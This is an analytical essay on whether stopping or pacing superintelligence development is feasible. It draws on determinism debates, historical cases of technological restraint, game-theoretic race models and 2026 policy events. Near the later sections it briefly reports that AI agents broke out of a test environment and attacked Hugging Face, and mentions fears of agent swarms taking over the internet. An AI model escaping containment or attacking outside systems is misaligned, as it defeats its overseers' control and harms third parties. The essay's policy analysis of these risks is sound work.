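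AI may even be an easier problem for the US government than climate change. The United States emits roughly an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide, but most of the leading AI companies operate under its laws. Acting alone, the government could stop a much larger share of frontier AI development than of global emissions. Chinese developers, who are some months behind, would still be free to continue.

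### The case for determinism

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about existential risk since the early 2000s, gave one of the more careful arguments that powerful technologies are bound to arrive. His technological completion conjecture, proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasons that neglected technologies get easier to develop as researchers improve their instruments and general understanding while working on other things, until a tiny effort is enough. AI training already follows this pattern, since better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips each year.

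Bostrom did not claim that the conjecture had to be true. Some capability might stay out of reach however long people tried. Or people might continue research in general but never develop one particular technology, as would happen if a permanent ban on superintelligence held. The conjecture also sets no date, and people who obtain a capability may choose not to use it.

In his later paper, Bostrom calls a general end to technological development hopeless, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he thinks it can make sense to give up particularly dangerous lines of work. For example, he would discourage research on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, which could make nuclear power slightly cheaper but bomb material easier to produce. He adds that even if every possible technology is bound to be developed eventually, people can influence the order, and it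 helps if the protective ones come first.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), three founders of Mechanize, a start-up working on automating jobs, go further. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, and argue that any barriers people put up "will only delay the inevitable". They say that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often more than once. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium. The founders estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

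They find the same pattern in societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, currency, tax officials and a professional army, though their ancestors had been separated from those of Europeans for more than 10,000 years.

The rest of their argument is economic. A machine could in principle do any task, so they expect a country that refused advanced AI to fall far behind. They also don't think countries could settle for tools that merely assist workers. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a company could send a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

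Barnett and colleagues argue that governments could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, and human cloning because it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They consider nuclear weapons a better test of whether a technology can be stopped, because nothing else could do what those weapons do, and several countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. They also cite Britain's failure to stop its industrial machinery from reaching other countries in the early nineteenth century, and American controls on strong encryption, which collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

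### What the evidence supports

Much of this evidence supports a weaker conclusion than inevitability. The telephone filings suggest that the world would have had telephones without Bell, but they aren't evidence that it would have had them if governments had jointly tried to prevent it, because no government tried. Britain tried to restrict machinery and the United States tried to restrict encryption, but each acted largely alone, and neither gave up the technology itself. As for GPT-4, the founders' own estimate suggests that progress had to wait for chips, which come from very few factories. If governments can restrict those chips, a halt is easier.

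In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance and the history of technology, questions the comparison between civilisations. If historians count a society as a civilisation only when it has certain technologies, then finding that all civilisations had them is circular. He points out that Cahokia, in North America, became a complex and powerful society without writing. This is a fair criticism, but we can infer little from differences between ancient societies about whether modern states could leave a powerful technology alone when their rivals might not.

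The economic argument is harder to answer. *On Inevitability* replies that humans would lose control of a superintelligent economy and so wouldn't receive the benefits. That is a reason to stop, but it won't persuade people who think the danger is exaggerated, such as investors who still expect to get rich.

The essay's other reply is that modern societies often give up valuable things for safety. It overstates this by calling nuclear power effectively illegal everywhere, when China is building many reactors. Grace lists a broader range of valuable technologies that people have slowed partly out of caution, including medical research, genetics, geoengineering and recreational drugs. Her examples show that people sometimes hold back a technology despite the prospect of profit. But slowing a technology is much less than stopping it, and none of these technologies offers a government the kind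 of military advantage that superintelligence might.

Another reason to doubt that superintelligence is inevitable is that so few organisations could build it soon. *On Inevitability* counts two frontier companies, both in the same city and both spending enormous sums to advance the technology slightly, and asks, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" The count leaves out Google and the leading Chinese developers, but a complete list would still be short, at least until cheaper training lets more organisations compete.

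Critics of determinism also point out that individuals have changed history. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov refused to approve firing a nuclear torpedo from his submarine. He may have prevented a nuclear war, as Petrov may have in 1983. But neither man could have prevented nuclear weapons from existing, so these cases show that individuals can affect how a technology is used more than whether it arrives.

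A closer parallel comes from the early 1990s, when the US military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think". A few officials could cancel the project, but other people still built powerful AI decades later, much as a determinist would expect.

The researcher Jan Kulveit thinks determinists wrongly assume that humanity's ability to act together will stay as it is. A civilisation that coordinated better could choose which technologies to develop. That is possible, but coordination may not improve in time if the decision is only a few years away.

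### Whether the belief makes itself true

Believing that superintelligence is inevitable may also help bring it about. O'Sullivan calls this the "manufacture of inevitability" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. If advanced AI seems near, investors fund it and researchers join the companies building it, while other approaches to AI lose money and talent. Governments put off regulation because they don't want to handicap their own companies.

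The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, similarly argues that talk of human-level AI adds "a veneer of inevitability" and gives governments an excuse to do nothing. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) quotes Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen's remark that, even if technology doesn't drive history, it matters that influential people believe it does.

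Belief can also hold a technology back. Maas gives the example of mechanised sawmills, which English investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly thought Parliament had outlawed them.

Belief in inevitability is convenient for people who want to build something dangerous. The Mechanize founders end their essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs if they want to help "accelerate the inevitable". The Cosmos Institute objects that this reasoning excuses people from blame for speeding up a harmful technology. The excuse is weak even if the technology is inevitable, because speeding it up can leave other people less time to prepare. The Mechanize founders may still be right about inevitability, since people can profit from a true belief.

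O'Sullivan's explanation is plausible, but he doesn't measure how much of the investment comes from a belief in inevitability and how much from hope of profit. If profit is the main motive, persuading people that AI is optional won't slow it much. He also argues that since the middle of the last century, researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. That criticism is much less convincing now that AI writes most of the code at some of the companies that build it.

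His argument does count against the claim that superintelligence will come whatever anyone does. If AI arrives sooner because investors and governments believe it must, its arrival depends at least partly on what they choose, whereas an asteroid's path doesn't depend on what astronomers believe.

### Technologies that people gave up

The best way to test determinism is to look for technologies that people could have developed but did not. Maas has gathered about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though many need further study. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) presents some of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage. A Soviet committee cancelled a national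 computer network that might have become an early internet.

Maas thinks people underestimate how often societies forgo a technology, because few remember the weapons that countries didn't build. Historians may also assume, sometimes with good reason, that an abandoned technology would never have worked. His list includes electric cars, which lost out to petrol cars in the United States in the early twentieth century. He argues that this was partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but batteries were also much worse at the time. If people dropped a technology because something else worked better, that is little evidence that they could give up one they badly wanted.

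#### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it and without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, then prohibited countries from developing or stockpiling such weapons.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments did not learn its scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989. This is a reason to doubt that whistleblowers would quickly expose a secret AI project.

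The Biological Weapons Convention had no system of inspections, so it is a poor guide to what a treaty with good inspections could achieve. America also gave up little by signing it. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, an essay in favour of holding back, concedes that there was no direct economic incentive to make biological weapons and that countries had more effective alternatives. The United States could tolerate some Soviet cheating because it still had nuclear weapons. If superintelligence gave a cheater a decisive advantage, or escaped the cheater's control, other countries might have no comparable protection.

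#### Human cloning and gene editing

Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and many countries soon banned cloning human babies. There is still no credible evidence that anyone has cloned one. Difficulty cannot be the only reason, since researchers in China cloned monkeys in 2018.

Barnett and colleagues are right that human cloning is a weak test of whether a technology can be stopped, because a cloned child would take decades to become useful to anyone. But it does show that moral revulsion can hold back a technology across many countries without a binding global treaty. Superintelligence does not yet inspire the same revulsion, and companies can profit from each step toward it.

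Germline editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that the child can pass on. The norm against using it for reproduction has been broken. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The norm survived, and for years afterwards nobody else announced a similar birth.

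He broke the norm with a small team, and the direct harm was limited to a few children. Other scientists and the authorities had time to respond. Rules that work by punishing the first violator are much less useful if the first violation could kill everyone.

#### The spread of nuclear weapons

In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Many people at the time expected the bomb to spread, and in that sense would have called its spread inevitable. Bostrom counts nine states that have nuclear weapons today. Sweden, Switzerland and Indonesia took an interest in the bomb, and South Africa built six before dismantling them. By Maas's count, governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

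Some governments held back from building nuclear weapons because they relied on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes. The expense and difficulty of producing bomb material also held governments back. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and doubts that governments could have kept control. Advanced chips now play a similar role in AI to the one enriched uranium plays in nuclear weapons.

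Nuclear nonproliferation was also only a partial success. Countries limited the spread of nuclear weapons after several had already built them, and none of the five countries that had tested one by 1964 has given them up. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and a policy that left nine countries with uncontrolled superintelligences would be a failure.

### How AI differs from these cases

The table compares these technologies by what countries lose if they hold back and how easily someone could cheat in secret.

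| Technology | What countries lose by holding back | How easily someone could hide a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Little, if they have other powerful weapons | Easily, because vaccine makers use similar equipment |
| Human cloning and germline editing | Some medical uses, but no quick military advantage | Fairly easily in a small laboratory |
| Nuclear weapons | A powerful deterrent | With difficulty, because making bomb material takes large facilities |
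| Superintelligence | Possibly great wealth, new medicine and military power | With difficulty at large data centres, more easily at small ones |

Forgoing AI would mean giving up more value than in the other cases, at least if superintelligence would do what its owners wanted. For now, though, a ban on AI would be easier to check than a ban on biological weapons, since a large data centre is much easier to find than a weapons laboratory.

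Maas is cautious about applying his cases to AI. He thinks past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. These conditions are weaker or missing for AI. Companies can sell each new model while working on the next, and several are competing to do so.

The small number of developers may partly make up for this, because a halt succeeds only if all of them hold back. If each independently has a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all do is 77% with five developers but 17% with 35. Nuclear weapons suggest a lower rate, since roughly three-quarters of the countries that pursued or considered them don't have them today. At that rate, the chance that all five developers would hold back is 24%.

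These calculations can't predict what AI companies will do, because the companies don't decide independently. Each is more likely to stop if it expects the others to stop.

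## Racing: when holding back makes sense and when it does not

People who oppose a halt usually argue that if we stop, others will not. This forecast counts against a halt only if a state that stops alone ends up worse off than one that keeps racing. It also leaves open whether the others would stop if they were sure that we would. Both answers depend on how much each side wants to win, how much it fears losing, and how likely it thinks the race is to end in disaster.

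### A game for two states

Suppose two rival states must each choose whether to build superintelligence or abstain. If both abstain, each gets a payoff of 5. If only one builds it and keeps control of it, that state prevails and gets 10, while the other loses and gets −5. A disaster gives both −100. The chance of disaster is p if either state builds, and for now we assume it is still p if both do. If both build and avoid disaster, each has an even chance of prevailing. The payoffs are illustrative, but many people would rank the outcomes in this order.

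If a state's rival abstains, the state gets 5 by abstaining too. If it builds, it gets 10 with probability 1 − p and −100 with probability p, an average of 10 − 110p. Building is better only if p is below 5/110, or about 4.5%.

If the rival builds, a state that abstains gets −5 unless there is a disaster, for an average of −5 − 95p. A state that also builds averages 2.5 − 102.5p. Building is better by 7.5 × (1 − p), which is positive unless disaster is certain. The size of the disaster doesn't affect the comparison, because disaster is equally likely whether or not the state also builds.

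If p is below 4.5%, each state gains by building, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither built. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 4.5% it becomes an assurance game, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to build if the other builds. Both holding back and both building are then stable, so two states can end up in a race that neither wants.

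| Chance of disaster (p) | Build while the other abstains | Abstain while the other builds | Both build | How sure a state must be that the other will abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | −6.0 | 1.5 | Even certainty is not enough |
| 5% | 4.5 | −9.8 | −2.6 | 93% |
| 10% | −1.0 | −14.5 | −7.8 | 53% |
| 20% | −12.0 | −24.0 | −18.0 | 26% |
| 50% | −45.0 | −52.5 | −48.8 | 7% |

The last column shows how much a state must trust its rival before abstaining becomes the better choice. At 5%, it must be nearly certain that its rival will also abstain, while at 20% it can abstain even if it thinks the rival will probably build.

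In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They think the assumptions that make racing attractive also make it extremely dangerous. For example, if superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, a rival that is about to lose has a strong motive to attack first. Their conclusion requires only that governments care about their own survival, not about humanity as a whole.

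If they are right, AI is in one way an easier problem than climate change, because a country that builds an uncontrollable superintelligence suffers the whole disaster itself. A country that burns coal gets all of the electricity but suffers only a small share of the warming, so it often gains by burning more whatever other countries do.

The threshold of 4.5% depends heavily on the payoffs. If prevailing were worth 50 instead of 10, a state would build against an abstaining rival at any risk below 30%. If disaster counted as −1,000, the threshold would fall to about 0.5%. Two governments could agree on every fact about AI and still be playing different games because one cares more about dominance.

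The worse a government thinks losing would be, the surer it must be that its rival is abstaining for holding back to make sense, although the payoff for losing doesn't affect the threshold. Suppose a government thinks that losing to its rival would mean subjugation, and rates that outcome at −50. At a 10% risk of disaster, it would then have to be 82% sure that the rival was abstaining, instead of 53%.

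### When a second builder adds to the danger

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an AI race that fear of disaster does not restrain, and contrasts it with a nuclear stand-off. When both sides in a stand-off can retaliate, a country that waits survives, and the more destructive a war would be, the more a country would have to gain before it struck first. In the AI race, the model assumes that waiting does not change the chance of catastrophe, so the expected damage does not affect when a state deploys its system.

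The same thing happens in the simple game when the rival is certain to build. But it doesn't happen when the rival would abstain too, because then abstaining removes the danger. The assumption also fails if a second project adds to the risk, which is likely if two projects mean two chances of an accident, or if each hurries because of the other.

Suppose the risk is 10% if only one state builds. A state that abstains while its rival builds gets a payoff of −14.5. If it builds too and the risk rises to q, its payoff is 2.5 − 102.5q, which is worse than −14.5 once q is above about 17%. Abstaining is then best whatever the other state does, so neither needs to trust the other.

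Two projects with independent 10% risks have a combined risk of 19%, which is above that threshold. With independent risks, abstaining is always best once each project's own risk is above 7.3%. But the risks may not be independent. If the risk comes from flaws in training methods that both states use, alignment will probably fail for both or for neither, and the second project will add little risk. A state that expects its rival to build will then still be tempted to race.

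### When the two sides disagree about the danger

Nobody can measure p, so each state acts on its own estimate, and the less worried state can lead both to build. Suppose American leaders think the risk is 1% and Chinese leaders think it is 10%. The Americans build because building looks better to them whatever China does. The Chinese would prefer that neither side build, but they expect the Americans to go ahead, so they build as well. By their own estimate, this gives them a payoff of −7.8, compared with −14.5 if they alone held back.

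Suspecting that a rival will build advanced AI can be enough to make a state build it too. At a 10% risk, a state builds if it thinks there is more than a 47% chance that its rival will. Each side therefore has a reason to find out what the other believes about the danger, and to make its own beliefs known.

Even the unworried side would gain from an agreement that held. By the American estimate, each state gets 1.5 from a race and 5 if both abstain. But a state in a prisoner's dilemma will cheat if it can, so the agreement needs inspections and penalties. In an assurance game, each state mainly needs to see that the other has stopped.

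How quickly cheating is detected matters in both cases. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns devices in AI chips that could enforce agreements, sets the value of keeping an agreement at 1 and the value of a catastrophe at 0. If losing is also worth 0, winning is worth 2, and a race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, a state gains by cheating only if it then has more than a 56% chance of winning the race that follows. A state that is caught at once has roughly an even chance of winning, so it does better to keep its word, while one that can build a long lead in secret does better to cheat.

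Experts' estimates of p differ enough to imply different games. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, said in July 2026 that some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2% to 20%, while others put it above 90%. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes Soares as saying that engineers who disagreed like this about a bridge would close it immediately. With the payoffs used here, 2% gives a prisoner's dilemma, 20% gives an assurance game, and at 90% a state should abstain even if it is 99% sure that its rival will build.

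*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The surveys don't imply 15% in particular, so the figure is a judgement. Two of the paper's seven contributors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

The model also allows one state to be ahead of the other. If both fear disaster enough, both pause. If neither does, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, they may face an assurance game, or the leader may pause while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. American opponents of a unilateral pause have this last case in mind.

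Roussel and colleagues find that states have more reason to race when they are confident that superintelligence is possible. This complicates their hopeful conclusion that growing alarm is making a moratorium more likely, because the events that caused the alarm in 2026 also made superintelligence look more achievable. Their evidence of alarm comes largely from open letters and opinion polls, which reveal little about what the leaders of either country believe.

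### When racing itself reduces safety

In his November essay, Amodei argued that the size of the risk from AI depends on the people who build it and the societies that govern it, so he objects to treating the risk as a fixed chance of disaster. In an older model of the AI race, the risk also depends partly on developers' choices, because they decide how careful to be.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a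 team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e to the team, so the cut gains it εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases the cut raises the risk of disaster by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

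If every team knows every other team's capability, the risk depends only on the gap between the best two teams and the enmity between teams, e. The leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by e. With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity (e = 1), it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk. If enmity is half as strong, it chooses 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%.

The table applies their formulas with μ = 1.

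| Teams | Enmity (e) | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These percentages are not forecasts, because μ and e have no measured values, but some of the patterns are useful. Less enmity always reduces the risk, and more teams usually increase it. Knowledge of capabilities makes the risk higher than complete ignorance does, because a leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. This applies to information about who is ahead, whereas inspections that show a rival has stopped would remove the reason to hurry.

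Every team in the model builds AI, with no option to abstain, and any team that goes slowly enough can make its AI perfectly safe. The model therefore addresses only how fast to build, and it assumes that alignment needs only time and care. If nobody could align a superintelligence at any speed, slowing down would not help.

### Strategies towards China

American proposals for dealing with China differ mainly in which part of the game they try to change. One proposal is to win the race with allies and use the lead to be careful. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei proposed denying authoritarian countries advanced chips and the machines that make them. This would slow those countries for a few years, giving democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully. A common legal framework would restrain the race between companies within democracies. Anthropic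 made a similar case in a paper about AI leadership in 2028, which attributes the American lead partly to export controls. It describes Chinese developers as talented, not far behind, and limited mainly by a shortage of computing power, which they have partly overcome through loopholes.

Both racing models give this strategy some support, since a leader with a comfortable margin can take more precautions. But the margin helps only if the leader uses it that way. Amodei admitted that American policymakers had largely rejected even chip controls and modest regulation, because there were trillions of dollars a year to be made. Trying to keep China permanently behind could also increase enmity, which makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Anthropic would profit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

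The Toda Peace Institute criticises relying on a coalition of democracies to handle a danger that affects everyone. It wants the United Nations General Assembly to start work on verification, and it wants a body with wider legitimacy to have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. This plan would give more countries a say, but it would still depend on the United States and China obeying the body's decisions.

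Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expected a state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance to sabotage the attempt, first through cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking the rival's data centres. They called this stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction". The threat of sabotage would serve as the threat of retaliation that is otherwise missing when AI is compared with nuclear weapons.

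The threat of sabotage could deter even a state that thinks disaster unlikely. At a 1% risk of disaster, building while a rival abstains has an expected payoff of 8.9. If sabotage would reduce that to 0, the state does better to abstain when the chance of sabotage is above about 44%. For deterrence to work, the rival has to find the project in time, and the state it attacks must not respond by starting a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points to several assessments of this kind of deterrence, including one by MIRI's David Abecassis on what would have to change before it could deter anyone. The paper also warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

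The remaining position is that nobody wins the race. *The Manhattan Trap* argues this from the risks of war and loss of control, and concludes that even a self-interested state should cooperate. Some researchers also doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, winning is worth less, and states can hold back with less trust in each other.

Slowing AI development in America might also slow it in China. AI Futures Project argues that if American companies slowed down, the American models that Chinese companies learn from would be less capable. This is a good reply to people who assume that China's progress doesn't depend on America's. The argument would be weaker if Chinese developers took the lead, since they would then have less to learn from American models.

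### From January to July 2026

In January, Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that if one company did not build it, others would do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop, given the technology's economic and military value and the lack of any way to enforce an agreement.

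Anthropic then acted on much the same view. In February, Dawn reported, it dropped a commitment to hold back potentially dangerous AI, and would no longer hold back if rivals were close to matching it. A player in an assurance game behaves this way when it expects the others to build, but so does a player in a prisoner's dilemma, so the decision alone is not enough to tell which game the company thought it was in.

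Anthropic's offer in June to pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so was more informative, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would prefer to keep going while the others paused. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* noted that the offer was not a promise to pause alone. According to Lawfare, Anthropic explained that it would not go first because it thought pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that was missing. Goldstein pointed out that Anthropic never mentioned China in its discussion.

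On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

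The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later. This limited request let people sign even if they disagreed about how large the risk was.

By a count that Mowshowitz quotes from the evening of publication, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter. But the signatories included many of the people who decide what their companies build, such as Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter.

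Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a situation in which everyone might be safer if the companies slowed down together, but any company that slowed alone risked defeat. That description fits an assurance game as well as a prisoner's dilemma. The two games differ in whether a company would slow down once it was sure that the others had. Altman told reporters that pacing more capable models was "in everyone's interest", which suggests that OpenAI would.

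Such statements are weak evidence because they are easy to make, and a company that secretly meant to race would also want its rivals to believe it would slow down if they did. Actions that set a company back are stronger evidence. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and by September the company had put off going public that year while it continued its safety work. Both set the company back, but much less than leaving the race would have.

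### Trump and the September appeal

By September the appeals had become more direct. In a letter published on the New York State Assembly website (2026) on 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together because they thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. A few days later the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

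In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for a substantial slowdown, which he had described as untenable eight months earlier. His reasons were that AI was speeding up AI research and that Hugging Face had been attacked. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

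Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*), as did Google's AI leadership, headed by Demis Hassabis (Garekar 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Musk's support is notable because critics of Anthropic's June proposal had cited his supposed refusal as a reason a slowdown could never happen. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, and saw no need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law before working on safety.

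ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) summarises Amodei's ranking of the agreements that governments might reach with China and other rivals. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Joint standards for testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. But he argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent.

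Holding back in small steps is a sensible way to reduce the temptation to cheat. A country that keeps its word while its rival cheats loses only a little, and can respond before the next step. This works less well if a single breakthrough could give the rival a decisive lead.

President Trump rejected the appeal within two days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports Trump's view that whoever wins with AI wins. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. According to Garekar, he sees AI as a contest with China that America should win with minimal regulation, and his allies have dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving. Congress was divided and had done little.

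Trump's position makes sense in the game if p is tiny and winning is worth a great deal. A leader who believes this will build advanced AI no matter what China does or promises. The company leaders mostly said they would slow down if others did, which is a coordination problem. Trump's answer also showed a lack of will to slow down. Inspectors could solve the coordination problem, but only a different view of the risks or the benefits could create the will.

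His government had already shown that it could hold companies back. Nolan reported that earlier in the summer Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures restricted access to finished models and did not stop the development of new ones, but they make it hard to argue that Washington has no power over the American side of the race.

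Other governments were more willing. At the United Nations later in September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", according to the Future of Life Institute's account, which accompanies Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day, Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation and common testing standards.

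### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The accord concerns AI in general, which is what Trump means by "super intelligence".

In early December, Reuters reported the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Amodei welcomed the Accord because it called for steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed.

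None of those steps limits how capable a model a company may build, or how fast it may build one. The Accord is still a form of coordination among rivals, reached within weeks of the president's refusal to slow down. Auditors could later help check a stricter agreement. But companies can abandon voluntary commitments under competitive pressure, as Anthropic did with its pledge in February.

### Amodei's three reasons

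In November, Amodei proposed a law to pace AI development but still called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely.

All three are reasons for not wanting to stop. Only the worry about authoritarian states also bears on whether stopping is feasible, because it assumes that those states would continue. It is therefore an argument against a halt by democracies alone, but not against a verified halt by everyone, since authoritarian states that also stopped would not build AI first. A defender could reply that a state might secretly break such a halt, and that losing to an authoritarian state would be much worse than losing a commercial race. That is a serious objection, but it concerns verification and trust.

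If AI could cure most major diseases within a decade, as Amodei hopes, mutual abstention is worth less to everyone than it first appears. The loss is smaller if narrower systems, or superintelligence built later, could provide many of the cures.

His argument depends mostly on his belief that safe AI is possible. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, so one of the most influential opponents of a halt does not treat AI development as unstoppable. He expects researchers to solve the technical problem in time, but if his estimate of p were high enough, his own reasoning would favour stopping. He would readily point out that this wouldn't stop his competitors.

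This promise is hard to rely on because Amodei, who would have to conclude that AI cannot be made safe, runs a company that investors valued at $965 billion in mid-2026. He may be sincere, and he has accepted some costly delays, but a government deciding whether to stop would be unwise to leave the judgement to the companies.

### What is known about China

China has supported some international cooperation on AI. In 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. None of these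 commits China to building less capable AI.

Some evidence suggests that China would not want to hold back. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which used Wu's plan to argue that a unilateral American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. But a company's ambitions are weak evidence of what its government would accept. American companies had similar plans when their own leaders asked for a slowdown. Goldstein thinks China's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to weaken the American lead. Even if it is, a country that is behind has a real interest in an agreement that stops the country ahead.

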